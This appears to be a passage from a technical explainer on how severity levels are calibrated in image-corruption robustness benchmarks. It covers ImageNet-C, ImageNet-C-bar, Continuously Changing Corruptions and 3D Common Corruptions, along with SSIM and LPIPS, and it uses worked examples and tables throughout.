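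ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps as the picture gradually changed scale. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0. Ranking models by flip rate gives a different order from ImageNet-C. VGG-19 flips less often than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but has a higher mCE (88.9 against 84.7). The flip rate does not measure whether answers are correct, so the program that always answers "panda" would again score perfectly.

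### What division by AlexNet's errors leaves unequal

Dividing by AlexNet's errors rescales the scores but does not change the images. It does not make level 3 of fog as hard as level 3 of noise, and it could not, because the divisor is a single number for all five levels of a corruption. The division makes corruptions equal only in the sense that AlexNet scores 100 on each.

Scores for other models still vary widely between corruptions. ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted glass. As with raw accuracies, we cannot tell from these two scores whether the network performs poorly on frosted glass or whether those images are too damaged for any network to improve much on AlexNet. To distinguish the two, we would need an independent measure of how much of the object remains visible.

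Adding up the errors at the five levels also hides how a model's error changes with severity. In another invented example, one model's errors under fog are 30%, 30%, 30%, 90% and 90% from level 1 to level 5, and another's are 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%. Both sets add up to 270, so the models have the same Corruption Error, but the first is much better in light fog and useless in heavy fog. An operator who knows how thick the local fog gets would need the scores for each level. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measures these separately, using random samples of 100,000 images.

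Averaging over corruptions loses information in the same way. In their notes, Hendrycks and Dietterich advise readers to check the results on all 15, because some methods help with some corruptions and harm performance on others.

### Level 5 and hidden objects

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use ImageNet-C to study steering, which means altering a network's internal representation of an image while the network is running. They try to remove the trace of a corruption from the representation and then measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. A corruption at its strongest setting may hide the object altogether, and accuracy on such images cannot return however well the removal works. Including them would therefore make every method look worse than it is.

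Some researchers nevertheless rely mainly on level 5. *SITA* (2021), which adapts a network to each test image as it arrives, reports its main results at that level only, following what it describes as recent practice, and puts the other levels in an appendix. This is defensible because differences between methods are likely to be larger where the damage is greater, and all methods are tested on the same images, so a hidden object makes the task harder for all of them.

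Images that level 5 makes unrecognisable affect a score averaged over all five levels much less than a score at level 5 alone. Suppose that, under some corruption, level 5 hides the object completely in half of the images and the other four levels hide nothing. These figures are invented, since Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test how often people could still recognise the object. A perfect viewer who never guessed would make no errors at levels 1 to 4 and 50% errors at level 5, which is 10% on average. If AlexNet's average error is 80%, the best possible Corruption Error is 12.5 instead of 0, which hardly matters for comparing networks with scores of 60 or 70. In a test at level 5 alone, however, the same viewer could reach only 50% accuracy, so a method at 45% would look mediocre even though it was close to the limit.

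Even when a corruption hides the object, a network may still name it correctly from the background, for instance by answering "ship" because there is water at the edge of the picture. A method that improved such guesses could then score higher at level 5 than one that was better at recognizing the damaged object, so testing all methods on the same images does not guarantee a fair ranking. The missing human check also matters for Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that the classifiers of the time were "decidedly subhuman". Studies they cite did find people better than networks on noisy and blurred images, but their own paper gives no human score on ImageNet-C with which to measure the gap.

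### The case for a fixed suite

Fixed distortions and strengths have these weaknesses, but Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to prevent two problems that tend to arise when each research group chooses its own to suit its purpose. The first is that the test changes from paper to paper, so nobody can tell whether methods are improving. The second is that researchers report only the corruptions on which their method does well.

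A failed experiment in the ImageNet-C paper illustrates the second danger. The researchers cleaned images with a standard noise-removal program before passing them to ResNet-50. The program helped with noise, so a group that tested only on noise could have published this as a success. But it also smoothed away fine detail in images with other kinds of damage, and the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1.

Fixed severity levels allow a fair comparison between two methods even if the levels are arbitrary, because both methods are tested at the same levels. The levels were also set before the new method existed, so its inventors could not have picked them to suit it. This is a strong reason to keep the files unchanged, even though better-spaced levels would be easy to produce. Comparisons between corruptions, however, still depend on the strengths that the designers happened to choose.

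Researchers using a fixed suite can still report results differently. They can average all five levels or use only the fifth, and they can include 15 corruptions or 19. Their baselines also differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention a group whose plain ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6 instead of the usual 76.7, so its final score of 74.3 understated how much its method had helped. Scores from different papers are comparable only when the levels, corruptions and baseline network are the same. Corruptions outside the original 15 have no official levels, so later designers have had to set their own, in some cases by matching them to the difficulty of ImageNet-C.

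## Setting severity by a reference model's accuracy

A designer can also use a reference model earlier than Hendrycks and Dietterich did, while still deciding how strong each distortion should be, and adjust the images until the model's accuracy is the same on all of them. The procedure is simple:

1. Fix a trained classifier $g$ and $n$ labelled images.
2. Apply corruption $c$ at a weak setting $s$ and record the accuracy, $A_c(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g(c_s(x_i))=y_i\}$.
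3. Raise $s$ in small steps and record the accuracy each time.
4. Choose a target accuracy $a$ and keep the setting at which $A_c(s)$ is closest to $a$.

Suppose a reference model has these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Blur radius in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under blur | 70% | 61% | 52% | 42% | 33% |

| Noise σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
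|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under noise | 71% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 24% |

For a target accuracy of 50%, interpolation gives a blur radius of 3.2 and a noise σ of 0.14, so these two settings count as equally severe. If a new model scores 66% under the blur and 58% under the noise, it beats the reference model by 16 points on blur and 8 on noise.

Step 4 works cleanly only if accuracy falls steadily as the setting rises, which doesn't always happen. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at low, middle and high settings of each distortion. On both datasets, the average loss of accuracy from glass blur was largest at the low setting and smallest at the high one. If accuracy both rises and falls as the setting increases, several settings can give the same accuracy, and the designer needs another reason to choose one.

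### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* whether methods that did well on ImageNet-C would also cope with unfamiliar distortions. They needed a second suite that looked different from ImageNet-C but was no harder, so that stronger distortions could not explain a lower score.

Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, blurs, colour changes and patterns that cover parts of the picture. Each corruption had ten severities, all meant to keep the images readable to people. For each corruption, they formed groups of five severities whose spread in error roughly matched the average spread across ImageNet-C's five levels. A candidate suite combined ten such groups, each from a different corruption, and the baseline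 model's average error on the suite had to be within 1% of its average error on ImageNet-C.

There are about 30 million ways to pick 10 corruptions out of 30, even before choosing severities, so Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 candidate suites. They measured how far each was from ImageNet-C in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of values in that layer for image $x$, a distortion $t$ has the description

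$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

the average change that it makes to those values. The distance from a new suite $N$ to the old suite $O$ is

$$d(N,O)=\mathbb{E}_{c\in N}\Big[\min_{c'\in O}\big\|\bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\big\|_2\Big],$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are corruptions at particular severities and the bar marks an average over random versions of a corruption, such as different noise patterns. The minimum matters because a new corruption should be far from every old one. Mintun and colleagues then ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each contributed to the distance on average, and kept the top ten. Among the candidate suites with these ten, they chose the severities that brought the average error closest to ImageNet-C's.

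Matching the difficulty also keeps the search from selecting corruptions merely because they are strong. Stronger distortions probably shift the hidden-layer activations further, so a search for distance alone would tend to pick the most destructive corruptions at their highest settings.

The match on the average is close. Their baseline ResNet-50 mislabels 58.1% of ImageNet-C's images and 57.7% of the new ones. Its errors on the individual corruptions are far apart, however:

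| Corruption | Error | Corruption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparkles | 32.4% | Blue sample noise | 68.6% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | Plasma noise | 71.7% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | Inverse sparkles | 76.7% |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | Single-frequency noise | 79.0% |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | Concentric sine waves | 84.7% |

ImageNet-C-bar is therefore calibrated only as a whole suite. It supports comparing a model's average error on the old corruptions with its average on the new ones. Mintun and colleagues made this comparison and found that error was higher on the new suite for every data-augmentation method they tested. The calibration does not support the claim that a model is weaker on sine waves than on sparkles, because the reference model also made more errors on sine waves.

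The choice of the ten corruptions also depends on a network. Blue sample noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, yet the two are far apart in the hidden layer's representation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this may be a failure of their measure, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. When they repeated the procedure for CIFAR-10, with a different network and small images, only five of the ten selected corruptions were the same.

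### Continuously Changing Corruptions

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calibrated severity much more finely to study test-time adaptation, in which a classifier keeps updating itself on the unlabelled images it receives. Some adaptation methods improve at first and later collapse, which the paper defines as falling below the accuracy of the same network without adaptation. The usual long test put the level-5 images of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, so a drop in accuracy partway through could have come from a failing method or just from a harder corruption.

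Press and colleagues' remedy is Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a stream of images in which one distortion fades out while another fades in and the difficulty stays roughly constant. They first interpolated the parameters of ImageNet-C to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Every image in the stream receives two corruptions in turn, for example motion blur at severity 2.5 and then snow at 1.25.

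Press and colleagues next measured the difficulty of every combination. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, and each pair has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of severities. They applied all of these to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images, producing more than 463 million corrupted images, and recorded the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. At an accuracy of 17%, the standard error for 5,000 images is about half a percentage point, so random error in the calibration is small.

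Each pair has a grid of accuracies, and a program searches the grid for a path. The path starts with the first corruption alone and ends when that corruption's severity reaches zero. Each step either lowers the first corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises the second's by 0.25. According to the published pseudocode, the program keeps the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target.

An invented grid with only three severities shows how this works. The entries are the reference model's accuracies.

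| | Second at 0 | Second at 1 | Second at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 2 | 40% | 28% | 15% |
| First at 1 | 58% | 42% | 27% |
| First at 0 | 76% | 60% | 41% |

For a target of 40%, the selected path has accuracies of 40, 58, 42, 27 and 41, which average 41.6. A path with accuracies of 40, 28, 42, 27 and 41 is steadier, but it isn't selected because its average of 35.6 is further from the target. Difficulty can thus vary along a path even when its average accuracy is near the target. The real grid is much finer, so neighbouring entries should differ less, and Press and colleagues describe the ResNet-50's accuracy along their transitions as stable.

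The target for the reference model's accuracy is 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. Each level has nine streams, which combine three random orders of corruptions with three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step). Each stream contains 7.5 million images. Over the full streams, the unadapted ResNet-50 scores 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% on the three levels.

Every path in CCC-Hard has 41 points, the most the grid allows. Under the published rules, a path reaches that length only if it runs from the first corruption alone at severity 5 to the second alone at severity 5. Difficulty almost certainly varies along these paths, because the same ResNet-50 averages 18.0% accuracy on single corruptions at severity 5, and the mixtures between the endpoints must be hard enough to bring the average down to 1.5%.

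The calibrated streams exposed failures that the older test had missed. An adaptation method called ETA reached 43.8% on the older sequence and seemed stable, but it averaged 1.1% on CCC-Medium, far below the 17.3% the network scored without adaptation. CCC revealed this partly because it is ten times as long. Its baseline is also steady, so a long decline in accuracy can't be blamed on a run of harder images.

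### When the reference model changes

Press and colleagues rejected AlexNet as a yardstick because it had become "less pertinent in present-day contexts". The same complaint now applies to ResNet-50. They also tested other networks on CCC without adaptation, including three from a newer family of designs, vision transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin and MaxViT).

| Network | CCC-Medium accuracy | CCC-Hard accuracy |
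|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 (reference) | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Swin | 33.2% | 9.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| MaxViT | 45.1% | 22.0% |

ViT-B/16 is more accurate on CCC-Hard than ResNet-50 is on CCC-Medium. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right only about 0.1% of the time, so ViT-B/16's accuracy means that many CCC-Hard images must still contain usable evidence of their class. The reference model's accuracy of 1.5% could not have shown this by itself.

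Higher scores for newer networks don't in themselves undermine the calibration, because better models should score better. It is a problem, though, if settings that were equally hard for the reference model are not equally hard for its successors. The results in the table suggest this may happen. From Medium to Hard, Swin loses almost three quarters of its accuracy and ViT-B/16 only about half, so the distance between the two levels depends on the network. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers is also stable on CCC. That is reassuring for long streams, but a stream passes through dozens of transitions or more, so its overall accuracy can be stable even if accuracy differs greatly between individual corruptions.

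Suites with the same average error for one network seem to stay fairly well matched for others. Mintun and colleagues' two suites were equally hard for ResNet-50, and they tested five other networks on both. For two of these, the error on the two suites differed by no more than about one point. For the other three, including a small vision transformer, the error was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. The gaps may be this small because mismatches in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged over ten corruptions.

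When corruptions are scored in smaller groups, a change in training alone can reverse which group is harder. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) splits ImageNet-C into two groups, one with noise, blur and pixelation and the other with the remaining seven corruptions. A standard ResNet-50 has an average Corruption Error of 81 on the first group and 73 on the second, so the first group is harder on AlexNet's scale. When the same architecture is trained with specially learned noise, the scores are 60 and 68, so the second group is harder.

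How far a match carries over probably depends on how closely related the corruptions are. A second paper by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), sorts 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, according to how much training on one corruption helps with another. It then measures how much accuracy each of 21 networks loses under every corruption. The losses have an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions of the same category, but only 0.10 between corruptions of different categories.

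Two kinds of blur matched on one network are therefore likely to stay roughly matched on another, while a match between blur and a colour distortion is much less likely to hold. A correlation doesn't measure how many points the match would be off by, and Laugros and colleagues deliberately chose networks with very different training, which may exaggerate the problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues' work on steering suggests that the problem persists in newer networks. Of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, only Gaussian noise and shot noise produced accuracy drops that were consistent across the networks they tried.

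Two networks with the same architecture can have different error rates on the same benchmark. The ResNet-50 of Mintun and colleagues has an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with about 61% for the one in the original ImageNet-C paper. The training recipes may differ, and Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading compressed files, which they warn can affect fine-grained distortions. When they trained their CIFAR-10 network ten times, its error under blue sample noise averaged 42.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. When error varies this much between training runs, a designer should calibrate the corruption on several trained copies, since relying on one could make the severity setting quite inaccurate. On ImageNet the variation was much smaller, at most 0.8 points for any corruption.

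### Equal accuracy on different images

A reference model can have the same average accuracy under two distortions but fail on different images. Suppose half of the test images show small objects and half show large ones. The model correctly classifies 20% of the small objects and 80% of the large ones under blur, and 50% of each under noise. Its average accuracy is 50% in both cases, so the two settings count as equally severe under this calibration. But the blur is far more dangerous if the classifier is used mostly on distant road signs, which appear small in the image.

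Researchers have a measure for this kind of overlap, called error consistency. As *Beyond accuracy* (2020) defines it, the measure compares two observers who label the same images and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong,

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

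The same formula can compare one classifier's answers under two corruptions. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 100 images correctly under blur and 50 of the same 100 correctly under noise. Then κ is 1 if the two sets of 50 are identical, 0 if they share 25 images, and −1 if they share none. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases, so a designer who matches only accuracy would accept them as equally good matches.

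Matching accuracies does make error consistency easier to interpret. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ can't be high when two accuracies are far apart, because $c_{\text{obs}}$ is at most $1-|p_1-p_2|$. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have accuracies of 17.3% and 42.0% on CCC-Medium, so their κ can be at most about 0.45, even if ViT-B/16 is right on every image that ResNet-50 gets right. A designer could match the accuracies first and then use κ to check whether the models fail on the same images.

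### Newer and several reference models

Recent work has moved only partly away from ResNet-50. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, raised the strongest setting of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B network performed at chance. But tests of adaptation still use the original CCC levels. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, kept all three levels. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still labels them with accuracies of about 34%, 17% and 1%, although its experiments include ViT-B/16, for which those figures are far too low. The labels have also begun to change, with *RDumb++* (2026) giving the middle level as "baseline level = 20".

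Lim and colleagues also used a reference model to choose corruptions, a cruder form of calibration. For a second test, they kept only the four ImageNet-C corruption types on which the unadapted model's accuracy was below 10%. A stronger model would probably score below 10% on fewer types, and perhaps on different ones.

Outside image classification, *CrowdCC* (2026), a suite for programs that count people in crowds, orders each distortion by intensity into light, moderate and high levels but does not claim that a level is equally difficult across distortions. This avoids a false impression of equality, but readers cannot use the levels to compare one distortion with another. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) argues that a score for comparing architectures should not depend on a chosen reference model, though it still reports a version of mCE as an additional comparison.

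A compromise is to calibrate on several reference models and report how much their results differ. In the invented example at the start of this section, a blur radius of 3.2 matched a noise σ of 0.14. Suppose a second network scores 58% at that blur radius, and noise lowers its accuracy to 58% only at a σ of 0.20. The designer could then report that the blur is equivalent to noise with a σ between 0.14 and 0.20, or choose the σ at which the two networks' average accuracy is the same as under the blur. The range is more informative because it shows how much the result depends on the choice of network. However, it is less reliable if the networks are similar. If all of them were trained on many blurred photographs and few noisy ones, they could agree closely on a setting at which blur and noise are far from equally difficult for a network trained on different data.

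## Setting severity by image similarity

A designer can also set severity without using any classifier's answers, by measuring how much each distortion changes the pictures. This requires a perceptual distance $d$, a computed estimate of how different two images look to a person. For corruption $c$ at setting $s$, the average distance over $n$ images is

$$D_c(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(x_i,c_s(x_i)\big).$$

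The designer picks a target average distance and adjusts $s$ until $D_c(s)$ reaches it. Two corruptions with the same average distance count as equally severe. The method needs no labels, so it works on any collection of photographs. However, one of the two corruptions may still lower a classifier's accuracy more than the other.

### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM compares two greyscale pictures in small matching windows. For each pair of windows it uses the mean brightnesses $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, which measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high if both windows are light and dark in the same places:

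$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

SSIM multiplies a score for matching brightness by a score for matching contrast and pattern. The small constants, usually $0.01^2$ and $0.03^2$ for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

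In a window with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, adding 0.1 to every pixel changes only the first factor and gives an SSIM of 0.984. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 leaves the mean unchanged but doubles the variance, and the SSIM falls to about 0.68. In a smoother window, such as a patch of sky with standard deviation 0.03, the same noise gives about 0.21. This is why Wang and Bovik's grainy photograph scored so much lower than the brightened one. SSIM is also very sensitive to small movements of fine detail. If the first window consists of light and dark stripes one pixel wide, shifting them by one pixel swaps light and dark and gives a score of about −0.91.

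LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two pictures. The network is usually an image classifier, but LPIPS ignores its final answer. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each feature that the layer detects. LPIPS rescales this list to length 1, which discards the overall strength of the response and keeps the mix of features. With $\hat g_l(x)$ for the rescaled activations in layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ for the layer's width and height, the description of an image is

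$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Dividing by the square root of the layer's area stops large layers from dominating. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses this version of LPIPS; the original also weights the features, using a dataset of human judgements. With AlexNet and its five usual layers, the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, because the activations are never negative. AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice those of a ResNet-50, so an LPIPS value is hard to interpret without knowing which network was used.

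### 3D Common Corruptions

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used SSIM to match the severity of 20 new corruptions to that of ImageNet-C. Most of the new corruptions use the depth of the scene, meaning the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel. Most ImageNet-C corruptions treat a picture as flat, so fog is no thicker in front of a distant hill than a nearby tree.

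For fog, they use a standard optical formula. If $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ the colour of the light scattered by the fog, and $d(x)$ here the depth, the foggy colour is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, 61% of the light from a tree 10 metres away reaches the camera, but 5% of the light from a hill 60 metres away does.

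To change the focus, the program cuts the scene into layers by depth and chooses one region to keep sharp. It blurs every other layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers. For camera motion, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a path and combines the views. Near objects smear more than distant ones, as they do in a real photograph. The moving camera also uncovers areas hidden behind objects, which a second program has to fill in.

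ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with a network called MiDaS. They checked this on 1,280 corrupted images of indoor scenes whose true depth was known. A network that predicts the orientation of surfaces made similar errors whether the corruptions used true or estimated depth (correlation 0.79). In another check, errors on their refocused images correlated at 0.80 with errors on images refocused in the commercial program Adobe After Effects. Both checks suggest the corruptions are realistic, though neither used a classifier.

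The strengths of Kar and colleagues' corruptions did not initially match those of ImageNet-C. For corruptions with a direct counterpart there, such as motion blur, they set each level so that its average SSIM equalled that of the same level in ImageNet-C. For the others, they increased the strength in steps within a similar SSIM range. They did this on 16,000 indoor images and excluded corruptions that change the viewpoint or hide objects, because the corrupted image no longer lines up with the original.

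Two distorted pictures can have the same average SSIM but be damaged in very different places. Suppose uniform blur gives an SSIM of 0.8 in every window. If a refocused picture keeps half its windows perfectly sharp, the other half must average 0.6 for the same overall score. The refocused picture is easier to classify than the uniformly blurred one if the main object is in the sharp half, and harder if it is in the blurred half.

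The errors of the surface-orientation networks give a rough test of the alignment. All figures are average errors on the same images, multiplied by 100.

| Network and training | Flat corruptions | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| UNet, clean indoor images | 8.15 | 7.08 |
| DPT, larger and more varied data | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| The same DPT, then trained on flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 |

The two suites are fairly close in difficulty, but training reverses which one is harder, as it did for the two groups of ImageNet-C corruptions that Laugros and colleagues compared. (The 3D suite also includes corruptions without a flat counterpart, which may account for part of the gap.)

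Kar and colleagues also made a 3D version for ImageNet and scored classifiers by mean corruption error (mCE). Training with learned noise clearly outperformed AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, on ImageNet-C, but the two performed similarly on the 3D version. A difference between methods on ImageNet-C may therefore disappear on another suite of nominally similar strength.

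### Measuring the levels of existing suites

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* keeps existing severity levels and measures how much each one changes the picture. It applies 59 distortions at five levels each to 5,000 photographs. Of the distortions, 19 follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on image quality, and 16 imitate faults in cameras or data transmission. The paper also classifies each distortion by its source, such as the lens or the compression software, and by its visible effect, such as blur or noise, so it can distinguish distortions that have the same effect but different sources.

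The same name and level can stand for very different strengths. These are the average LPIPS distances for two programs that both produce "Gaussian blur":

| Program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C style | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Image-quality research | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

Level 4 of the second program is weaker than level 2 of the first. To match level 1 of the first, a designer would choose a setting just above level 3 of the second. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) supports this match, at 27.5 dB for the first program and 27.4 dB for the second. PSNR is squared error rescaled to decibels, and lower values mean more damage.

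Measuring the levels can also reveal mistakes. In the ImageNet-C group, elastic stretching has LPIPS distances of 0.424 and 0.511 at levels 1 and 2, but only 0.207 at level 3. Five of the image-quality distortions have a PSNR of 50 at every level, which is the paper's value for images with practically no measurable change, so a model tested on them would seem perfectly robust.

But the measures disagree about which distortions are strong, as a comparison of colour saturation with defocus blur shows:

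| Distortion | PSNR (lower is stronger) | 1 − SSIM (higher is stronger) | LPIPS (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, level 1 | 22.9 | 0.051 | 0.112 |
| Saturation, level 5 | 12.7 | 0.159 | 0.337 |
| Defocus blur, level 5 | 20.7 | 0.031 | 0.534 |

Even the mildest saturation change is stronger than the heaviest blur when measured by SSIM, but blur is by far the strongest of the three distortions when measured by LPIPS. A designer who matched saturation to blur by SSIM would therefore have to make the colour change almost invisible, and a classifier's high score on it would be very weak evidence of robustness.

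The SSIM figures may not be comparable across the paper's results. Gaussian blur with a PSNR of about 24 has a 1 − SSIM of 0.009 in the results for ImageNet-C corruptions and 0.202 in the results for image-quality distortions. The two calculations probably used different settings, so the ranking by SSIM may partly reflect the software. This is a practical problem for calibration, because setting distortions to equal SSIM works only if everyone computes SSIM in the same way.

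AlexNet's errors provide an independent check on PSNR. Averaged over the five levels, brightness has a PSNR of 14.2 and impulse noise 15.0, so brightness is slightly the stronger distortion by this measure. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that brightness raised AlexNet's error by 13 points and impulse noise by 49. The two studies used different photographs, but that is hardly enough to explain such a gap. The LPIPS distance is well above that of JPEG compression (0.31) for impulse noise (0.50). This matches the order of AlexNet's error increases, since JPEG compression raised error by only 17 points, but one pair of corruptions is a weak test of LPIPS.

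### Image quality and classifier accuracy

In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested whether image quality scores predict a classifier's errors across all of ImageNet-C. They used four scores computed from the distorted image alone and three classifiers (ResNet34, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B). For each combination, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict from the score whether the classifier would be right.

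The reported AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. AUC is the probability that a correctly classified image ranks above a misclassified one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores did little better at ranking the 75 combinations of corruption and level by average accuracy. The best rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order.

Drenkow and Unberath explain this with a causal diagram. The image separately determines the quality score and the classifier's answer, so once the image is fixed, the score adds no information about the answer. This doesn't by itself imply a weak correlation across images, since a common cause can produce a strong one. As Drenkow and Unberath go on to say, the correlation depends on whether the score and the classifier respond to the same features of the image. The experiment is better evidence than the diagram that these four scores mostly don't respond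 to the same features as the classifier.

Other scores do use information about the task. One was the highest probability that a trained classifier gives to any class, correct or not. Swin-B's highest probability predicted ConvNeXt-B's correctness with an AUC of 0.83, and its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.91. Another score used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how clearly an image matched one of the 1,000 class names. Versions of this score had rank correlations of about 0.94 to 0.96 with average accuracy, but none had an AUC above 0.70 on individual images.

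The CLIP score looks promising for calibrating severity, where averages matter more than single images, but using it is close to using a reference model again. CLIP in effect classifies the image by comparing it with the class names, and the score measures the confidence of that classification. A designer who uses it avoids training a classifier on ImageNet but still depends on one network's strengths and weaknesses.

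The four weak scores do not include SSIM or LPIPS, which may well do better because they compare the distorted image with the clean one. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a measure built to fit human opinions of quality will also reflect how hard images are for a classifier. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* takes similar care, treating its measurements as descriptions of distortion strength rather than predictions of how hard a task will be.

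### A distortion budget in LPIPS

The limit on an attack can also be a perceptual distance. Ideally, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* would allow every altered image that a person can't distinguish from the original. No formula describes that set exactly, so the paper instead uses all images within an LPIPS distance of ε from the original. The attacker may warp the image, recolour it or add noise, in any combination, as long as the result stays within that distance.

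To see how well LPIPS matches human vision, the researchers ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

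The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different. The last two attacks search directly within an LPIPS budget.

| Attack | Medium budget | Noticed | Large budget | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4/255 | 11% | 8/255 | 39% |
| L2 (0-to-255 scale) | 1,200 | 12% | 2,400 | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 0.125 | 16% | 0.25 | 51% |
| Warping (StAdv) | 0.05 | 17% | 0.1 | 37% |
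| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 0.06 | 42% | 0.12 | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | 0.5 | 9% | 1 | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 0.5 | 27% | 1 | 45% |

Such a table can put very different attacks on one scale. For example, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 1,200 are about equally visible. But recolouring is more visible than the other attacks in its row. At its small budget of 0.03, participants noticed it in 14% of pairs, which is much closer to the rates for the other attacks at their medium budgets. The paper still tests its ImageNet models with the medium budget for every attack, so recolouring is considerably more visible than the rest in those tests.

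Across the attacks and budgets, LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs noticed. This correlation is between averages over many pairs, whereas Sen and colleagues looked at particular photographs when they found that distances between network features failed to fit their data. Both results can be true, because a measure can rank whole attacks well and still be wrong about a given image. Such errors matter less for setting a budget than for guaranteeing that no altered image is noticeable.

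An attack can also exploit errors in the distance measure. When both attacks had an LPIPS budget of 0.5, participants noticed perceptual PGD in 9% of pairs and the Lagrangian attack in 27%. This may be because perceptual PGD leaves part of its budget unused, or because the stronger Lagrangian attack finds visible changes that alter AlexNet's features only slightly.

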